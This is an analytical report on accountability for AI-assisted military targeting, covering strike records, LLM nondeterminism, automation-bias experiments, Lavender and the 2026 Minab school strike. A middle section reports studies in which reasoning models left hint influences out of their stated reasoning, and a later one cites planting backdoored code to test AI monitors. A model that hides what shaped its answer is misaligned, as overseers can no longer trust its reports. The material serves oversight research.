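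The department had planned to remedy this with a department-wide data platform, which its 2023 instruction on civilian harm assigned to the Army. The platform was to use standard formats where practicable, provide special handling for classified material and let the public submit information. By February 2025 the Army had finished three of five preliminary releases, and the platform was due to go into use on 1 October.

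The Army then stopped paying for the platform, and it was not delivered, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). The Secretary of the Army had proposed scrapping both the action plan behind the platform and the instruction. As of April 2026, the Secretary of Defense had not announced a decision. The Joint Staff disputed some of the inspector general's conclusions and wanted the report to say that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

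A shared index could help even without a new platform. It might list only a strike number, the date, the approximate place, the office that holds the full file, and the file's hash. A reviewer with the right clearance could then find the file, and anyone could later use the hash to confirm that it had not been changed. For a secret operation, however, the index entry might also have to be classified.

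### Running the model again

Some of the record can be complete without being understandable. Aegis and Patriot followed fixed rules, and ARI points out that engineers could in principle trace why a given input produced a given output. In the Tornado case, investigators did find a rule that was too broad. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it in millions or billions of numbers. A programme office could save all those numbers and every step of the calculation for the truck, but an investigator could not tell directly from them whether the software had reacted to the truck's shape, its shadow or the trees.

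An investigator could instead run the model again. If it gives the same answer, the investigator can change the input, for example by removing the shadow. An image-recognition program may well repeat its result exactly on the same equipment. Large language models, which can summarise intelligence and propose options, repeat their results less reliably when they run on shared servers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a language model gave 80 different answers when researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They had set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so it should always have chosen the most probable next token, or fragment of text. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York"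 and eight gave it as "New York City", and further differences followed.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions for each request. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues a different text.

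Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. That might be too slow for a busy headquarters, although the researchers had not put much work into speed.

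A strike record should include the hardware and server settings as well as the model version, because they can affect the model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size and the number and type of processors could shift one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described this problem as affecting models at temperature zero.

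Confidence scores may vary too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities that language models assign to tokens and found that they varied little between runs when close to 0 or 1, but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. A token probability is not the same as an image program's score for a truck, but if a language model had produced the 0.71, it would fall in the unstable range.

The record has to contain the output that people actually saw, because an investigator who regenerates it later may get something else. Rerunning the model many times can still show how typical that output was. If the model recommends the strike in 990 runs out of 1,000, the recommendation was typical. If it does so in 550, the commander acted on something close to a coin toss and probably had no way of knowing it.

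### Whether stated reasons can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve these reasoning traces for decision-support systems. How useful the traces are to an investigator depends on whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 publicly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with one that pointed to a particular wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young concluded that the hint had influenced it. Models switched 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint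 that added text to the question. Another AI model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

It did so in 69.7 per cent of cases. The best model acknowledged the hint 89.9 per cent of the time and the worst 39.7 per cent, and larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
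|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader expected | 77.7% |
| Illicit access to the answers | 79.4% |

The lowest two rates are the most worrying for targeting. An officer might type "we think this is the launcher" into a request, or the software might have labelled the same truck a launcher an hour earlier. Either could influence the model's answer without appearing in the explanation it gives.

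The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young also used a method that searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three AI models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, and a rate of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9 for the expert's opinion. Young was extending an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, who had found a rate of 39 per cent for a model that scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test. Young thinks more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment probably explain the difference.

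Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a model doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three fairly small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible because any explanation leaves things out. An analyst who correctly describes a truck's launch rails, for example, may not mention a colleague's earlier suggestion. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer, so searching for mentions can mislead in both directions. But an omitted influence is a problem for an investigator even if everything in the explanation is true.

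Young's results also give a practical reason to save more than the final answer. In a rough keyword count across all 12 models, some mention of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a log that stored only the final answers would have lost about two thirds of these mentions. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

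The percentages come from exam questions with planted hints, so they cannot be applied directly to military software, but they do support treating a reasoning trace as a lead to follow up. To check it, the investigator can delete the officer's suggestion from the original request, run the model many times and see whether it still recommends the truck. This test requires a log of the entire request, including whatever the officer typed.

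### Flight recorders and glass boxes

Engineers often cite the flight recorder as a model for AI logs. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes a draft standard for a device that would continuously record a robot's sensor data and internal status. With a common standard, accident investigators would not have to learn a new format for each robot, and the same would be true of drones from different manufacturers.

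According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a flight recorder is trustworthy because its operator neither builds it nor controls who opens it. An AI system's own log is like a logbook written by the crew, which may be accurate but requires readers to trust the crew. The paper proposes adding a secure hardware component that measures which software is running, with an endorsement from the hardware's maker and a check by an independent reviewer. This would help show that the approved software had written the log. The log would still be needed to show who authorised what.

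A military service owns the weapon and the recorder, usually investigates its own strikes, and can classify the results, which puts it in a different position from an airline. Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for this situation. They wanted a treaty banning most autonomous weapons and needed a way to verify after an attack that a person had controlled it.

Under the scheme, the state keeps the full record of each attack, including the video and data the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. A "glass box", whose hardware and software anyone can inspect, stores a hash of the record and the time. A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fired. An international body regularly collects the hashes but does not see the video. Months later, it can ask for the record of a particular attack,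 chosen at random or on suspicion, and check that record against the hash.

The scheme would protect tactical secrets better than handing over the recordings. The time stamps on a stolen list of hashes would still show how many attacks a force had made and when, so Gubrud and Altmann go too far in saying that such a list would reveal no useful intelligence. Altmann thinks the added cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, but he accepts that researchers still need to study how a state might cheat. Pictures of hands on a console also could not establish that the operator had thought about the target.

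The United States could borrow part of this idea without a treaty. A command could send the hash of each strike record to the inspector general as soon as the commander approves the strike, and send further hashes as the outcome becomes known. The inspector general would not have to store video or delay a strike. If the command later produced a record that did not match its hash, or produced no record at all, the inspector general would know something was wrong.

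## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

A hash sent to the inspector general can help show that nobody has altered the record of an approval, but not whether the commander would have noticed a mistake in the software's recommendation. Psychologists study whether people notice such mistakes by giving them a task with known answers and advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong. Much of the early work used students and pilots in flight simulators, and experiments with military personnel are more recent.

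Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An analyst makes a commission error by accepting the software's labelling of a fuel tanker as a launcher when the video suggests otherwise, and an omission error by missing a real launcher because the software did not flag it. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

### Students, pilots and radiologists

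*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students completed simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch gauges and press a button as they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave false instructions on six others.

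Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, and only one of these students followed none.

The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. They also did better overall than the students without it, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68, because the aid's help with ordinary events outweighed the extra mistakes they made when it failed. But this count gives all mistakes equal weight, and a strike on the wrong vehicle does far more harm than a missed gauge in a simulator.

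Professional pilots made a similar mistake on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The warning system falsely announced an engine fire, and nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking operators how they would handle a doubtful recommendation is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. Interviews after an incident can also be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in tests that pilots of highly computerised aircraft tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, much as some of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent.

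Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

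| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to hospitals, because the AI product was simulated. Still, the most experienced group's accuracy fell by almost 37 percentage points on a familiar kind of image.

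### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz, whose office revised Directive 3000.09, has also studied the problem experimentally. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), he and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, people had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

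People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes both good and bad changes, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Reliance on AI may therefore rise with a little familiarity and fall with greater knowledge. People who had answered every practice question correctly switched 18 per cent of the time on AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had answered none correctly.

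All 9,000 were members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The trials counted include those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, AI background and other differences predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

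The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging evidence about future officers, but cadets have not yet commanded anyone in combat. They volunteered for the study and took the test three years after the public did. Training may explain the difference, though the experiment did not compare trained and untrained cadets. It also did not measure omission errors.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The figure may overstate aversion because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four out of nine rounds, so one would expect about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them.

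### Simulated strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that civilians relied much more heavily on a machine in simulated drone strikes. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

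When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. When it agreed and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by an average of 16 per cent, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. They were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

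The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but people in the drone experiment could no longer see the symbol and had only their memory and the robot's advice. Accepting advice is more reasonable when there is so little to check it against. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military targeting. The closest military parallel is probably a commander who sees a label and a score but not the evidence behind them.

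A much larger study of military personnel found the opposite tendency. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky writes that he and his two co-researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, though he notes that this is a single study with clear limits.

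The result is strong evidence against assuming that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because soldiers can be reluctant to approve a machine's targets without being able to tell which ones are wrong. It is also hard to reproduce in an experiment how a soldier would review the hundredth target of a night shift.

### Time, training, explanations and a second reviewer

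These experiments do not isolate the effect of time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch on AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds changed both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible. In the drone experiment, people could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still usually deferred to the robot, so more time may help only if there is something to check.

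Training can help, depending on its content. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six false instructions, while those who had learned about automation bias and how to guard against it followed 2.59. Just telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly improve their performance, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. None of the training reduced omission errors.

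The pairs did no better than the students working alone. The second student was supposed to help watch the instruments but also had multiplication problems to solve, much like a watch officer in a busy headquarters who glances at the analyst's screen between other jobs. The experiment did not test a second reviewer who worked separately from different evidence.

Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites other flight simulations in which making people responsible for accuracy or overall performance reduced the bias. Requiring people to sign an approval may therefore do little to make them check more carefully if they do not already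 feel responsible.

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made little difference in the comparable public sample. The survey described the adviser in general rather than giving a confidence score for each target, so the result is weak evidence of how an analyst would treat a score of 0.71.

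Explanations can increase acceptance without improving error detection. *Black Box Warfare* found that giving people more detailed information removed the difference in how willing they were to accept human and machine recommendations. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended turning left or right. When the aid was wrong, people who saw more about how it worked followed it 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that transparency made people worse at catching errors, but there was no sign that transparency made them better. Both groups followed the aid more often when it was right.

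Newer AI systems raise similar problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote software. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. In targeting, an analyst advised by AI could therefore fail to say "I don't know" when that is the most useful answer.

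Evidence from intelligence work is especially scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in the field. The only directly relevant result it found was that ten expert reviewers judged fabricated reports on cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did real ones.

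### What an approval log leaves out

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 of the wrong ones and reject 45 of the 900 correct ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 855 | 70 | 925 |
| Rejected | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 925 approved recommendations, 70 (7.6 per cent) are wrong, compared with 10 per cent if there had been no review. The reviewers modestly reduced the error rate but also rejected 45 good recommendations. Each of the 925 has a human approval in the log.

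The log would contain the same totals if the reviewers had no skill. If they rejected 75 recommendations at random, on average they would remove 7.5 wrong ones and 67.5 correct ones. About 92.5 of the 925 approvals would then be wrong, which is 10 per cent again. To tell the two teams apart, an auditor would need to find out which recommendations were wrong.

A second reviewer with the same success rate could reduce the 70 errors to 49. If that reviewer also rejected 5 per cent of the remaining correct recommendations, 5.7 per cent of the final approvals would be wrong. Both figures depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If both misread the same screen in the same way, all 70 errors could remain.

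### The reports of 20-second approvals

The best-known claim about hurried approvals in war concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants. Lavender helped list 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war, according to GRIP (2025), a research institute. This is Beirut's *Algorithms lavender and the art of war* recounts the testimony of an unnamed source who spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target and felt like an administrative "buffer". Reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at that speed and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. The 37,000 were potential targets, and the figure does not show how many of them officers approved for attack.

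The Israeli military denies that AI decides whom to attack, and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the military's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, though the article also lists automation bias as a challenge. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds still complies with this principle, so it does not settle the dispute.

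Outside accounts conflict. David Kovar, a cyber and AI specialist with US defence contracts, said in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel was not using people to check whether AI-generated targets were legitimate. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the errors came partly from policy, as they did when the US Army trained Patriot crews to trust their system, and more careful officers might have made little difference. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that targeting procedures probably varied between sectors and commanders, so even an accurate account from one officer may not be typical.

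The 20-second claim is testimony about behaviour and does not measure how often officers caught errors. Estimating an error rate requires knowing how many recommendations were wrong, how many of those the officers rejected, and what other staff had already checked. The experiments with Israeli personnel do not refute the claim, because people can be wary of AI in a study and still approve targets quickly when their unit expects it.

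### Ways to test the reviewers

The most direct test is to insert known errors and count how many of them people catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies whose AI agents do research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and measure the share that neither AI monitors nor people notice. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for scientific work, recommends establishing the right answer independently and then introducing a single known error. A military trainer could take an old case in which investigators had confirmed that a vehicle was a tanker, relabel the vehicle as a launcher, and add the case to an analyst's queue.

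A test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If reviewers catch 30 out of 100, their true detection rate is probably between about 20 and 40 per cent, but if they catch 6 out of 20, it is probably between about 15 and 50 per cent. Testers should also count how many correct recommendations reviewers reject, because reviewers can catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

The main danger of testing reviewers with planted false targets is that one might reach a weapon. Testers would have to use a training network or reliably block the false target after approval. The tests also take up reviewers' time, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases, so their results would overstate how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

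Minimum review times are simpler to enforce. The five-second minimum that ARI proposes for autonomous weapons would prevent an instant click. But the pilots who shut down healthy engines and the people who deferred to a random robot suggest that a timer alone will not make anyone look for contrary evidence. A longer minimum might cause a unit to miss a fleeting target, or expose troops to attack while they wait.

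There is a better rationale for requiring a second source of evidence for each target, as one congressional proposal of 2026 would do. Its benefit is limited, however, since many students followed the computer even though they had perfect gauges. One remedy would be for an analyst to identify the vehicle from a separate image before seeing the software's label. This would not remove the bias, because people in the drone experiment also gave their own answer first and then often abandoned it, but it would put the original judgment and the change of mind into the decision record. It would also require another sensor pass and more staff time, and would have little benefit if the same software processed both images.

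Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to give people control but don't. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, and checking afterwards whether they could have changed the outcome. War on the Rocks describes a problem that tests of what reviewers approve would miss, where a commander never sees the best option because the software has left it out. A trainer could test for this by removing a good option and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

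Any of these remedies can fail when there is too much material to review. In the US Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 planning problems in an hour, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Even at 20 seconds each, one person would need more than 33 hours to review 6,000 solutions. According to Breaking Defense, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people would have to check whether the plans were viable. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives his example of a subtle error, in which the software failed to choose the right sensor for the weather.

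Supporters of AI can fairly point out that people working alone also make mistakes. In a later experiment, DASH-3, human planners took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable. The figure for the best software was 97 per cent, according to the US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. That comparison is between the best software and typical human performance, comes from the service developing the technology, and concerns plans rather than the identification of targets. But if the software is that much better at a task, a reviewer who often overrules it could make the results worse.

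The 7.6 per cent error rate in the worked example would be an improvement if analysts without software got 15 per cent wrong, but worse if they got 5 per cent wrong. A fair trial would give the same cases to the software alone, to people alone and to people using the software, and count both missed launchers and other vehicles mistaken for launchers.

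## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Military staff used AI to help find and rank targets on a far larger scale than in the Air Force's planning experiments. Their best-known tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. On the first morning, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, and a preliminary military investigation reportedly found American forces responsible. Much has been published about what Maven can do, but very little about how officers approved any particular target, including the school.

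### From data feed to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the Maven Smart System is one product of it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on demonstrations, news reports, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. These sources are better evidence of what the software can do than of how Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it.

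Maven collects drone video, radar images, intercepted signals, documents and other data that used to be held in separate systems. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024 and now uses significantly more, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst reviews the label. When a user selects a target on the map, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result through the sensor feeds.

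People therefore make at least three different judgments: an analyst confirms a label, a user selects a target, and someone orders the strike. An analyst who confirms that a box contains a building has not established who uses the building, and someone choosing which of two aircraft to send may treat the target as already decided.

Maven also includes large language models, and news organisations have reported that staff used Anthropic's Claude through it during the war. An analyst can ask a question in ordinary language and receive information and proposed courses of action. A former technology chief of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that the models could also process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. A proposed course of action is harder to check than a yellow box because the analyst can't compare it with a single image.

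The best argument for Maven is that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had needed eight or nine systems and had moved detections between them by hand. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

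### 13,000 targets in 38 days

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. In March Defence Industry Europe reported a total of more than 5,500, and Al-Monitor (2026) cited a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day. Stanley gave the final figure in May, saying the operation had used Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense.

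The strikes averaged about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day the average was one every 86 seconds or less. These intervals don't measure how long an officer spent on each decision, because many teams worked at once and staff had prepared some of the target lists before the war. But the pace indicates how much checking there was to do. If each of 342 targets needed half an hour of an analyst's attention, the work would take 171 hours a day, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

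Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, presented the pace as proof of the technology's value. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning and high-speed US strike*, he said that planning took a fraction of the time it did in earlier conflicts of this scale, and that forces carried out more than twice as many strikes a day. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes his prediction that people will remember the campaign as the first large combat operation that was "really driven, enhanced" and made much more productive by AI.

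Sankar, whose company sells the software, makes a different comparison from CSIS, which says that striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Neither comparison separates the effect of the software from that of the number of aircraft and missiles available, or the years analysts had spent building target lists. An Army exercise series in 2023 and 2024 gives better evidence of the effect on staffing. A cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, a result also cited by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The reduction in staff is impressive, but it leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

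CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Testing that claim would require knowing how often staff using Maven approved the wrong target, and the department does not appear to have published such a figure for the campaign. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Breaking Defense reported that the department's users processed 20 billion tokens a day, but that figure measures the volume of text passing through the models, not the quality of decisions.

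Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI tools could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the AI systems his command was using.

The department was already committing to Maven for the longer term. On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. He moved its oversight to Stanley's office, the CDAO.

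### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counted at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. The vast majority of the dead were children. Airwars identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees to link siblings and parents. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In a letter of 13 July 2026, 25 Democratic senators cited reports of about 120 children among at least 175 dead (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Airwars total is a minimum, so it is consistent with the higher totals, but the number of children killed remains uncertain.

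Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships, and the evidence for this is strong. Video that the investigative group Bellingcat matched to the location shows a Tomahawk hitting the adjacent base that day, and munitions experts who examined pictures of fragments for NBC News and CNN found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the conflict is known to operate the missile. The number that hit the school is less certain. The news agency AP (2026) refers to at least one American missile and Airwars to at least two, while Just Security reconstructs three strikes.

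President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. In July Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but suggested, without giving evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm. It had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

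### An old entry in the target database

The preliminary investigation traced the strike to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which Central Command officers had used to work out the coordinates, according to people who described the investigation to The New York Times. The school building had once been part of the base. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting similarly told The Washington Post (2026) that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

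Later reports, as relayed by the senators, suggest that an analyst wrote in a 2019 note that the former naval facility now seemed to be a school. The analyst entered the note in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. In a separate letter asking the department what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026).

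The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, attributes the failure to the DIA's databases. The agency runs an old system, MIDB, alongside its intended replacement, MARS, and the transition is late. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address the reported flaws and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

Software such as Maven is partly meant to solve this problem by joining systems that do not exchange data, but it can combine only the sources connected to it. Public accounts do not make clear whether Central Command's sources included the tool holding the 2019 remark. If that tool was not connected, an officer could have had well over a hundred feeds on one screen but not the remark.

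In July CNN reported a more serious allegation, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources said that senior commanders had gone ahead despite repeated warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was years out of date. The alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets, and the sources said that commanders ignored them for "expediency". Harici, a Turkish news site, citing the same CNN report, says that staff needed a senior officer's approval to add a target to a strike list. The sources are anonymous, and the department has not released the alerts or the approvals.

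### Whether AI played a part

No public finding establishes that AI selected the school, ranked it or recommended striking it. Officials have confirmed only the general use of the software in the campaign, which is not evidence about its part in this strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

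Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists ahead of a possible war. Its sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They are probably right that the error began with people, since their account matches what officials told the newspapers about the preliminary findings. Kaine also says the targets of the first strikes came from preselected lists, which makes it less likely that software first found the school that morning.

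Semafor goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than people and might have spotted the changes in the satellite images. That depends on the software's task. A model that compares old and new images might have detected a school, but one that ranks targets from a database would probably have relied on the entry "naval facility" to rank the building.

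It is also possible that Maven handled the old entry after people wrote it. The software manages target lists and supports both deliberate planning and fast strikes. It might have ranked the site, matched it with a Tomahawk or only displayed it on a map. It is not publicly clear whether the platform with the alerts was Maven or another system.

### Stale data, a wrong recommendation or a failed check

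Three kinds of failure could have put the school on the strike list, and each would have left different records.

| Possible failure | Public evidence | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The target data were stale | Consistent reports from officials; no published findings | The database entry with its full editing history; the images each reviewer used; the 2019 remark and a list of who could open it |
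| Software made a wrong recommendation | None | The run-time log: whether a model labelled, nominated or ranked the site, with its inputs, version and scores |
| People failed to check | Anonymous sources on the ignored alerts | The alert as it appeared on screen; who dismissed it, when and for what reason; what the approving officer had seen |

An investigator could distinguish bad data from a software fault by correcting the entry to "school" and running the same version of the software again. If the site disappears from the list, the software was working properly from bad data, but if it stays, the software itself is faulty. An investigator would also want to know whether the software received the entry's date along with its coordinates and category, because without the date it could not warn anyone that the information was ten years old.

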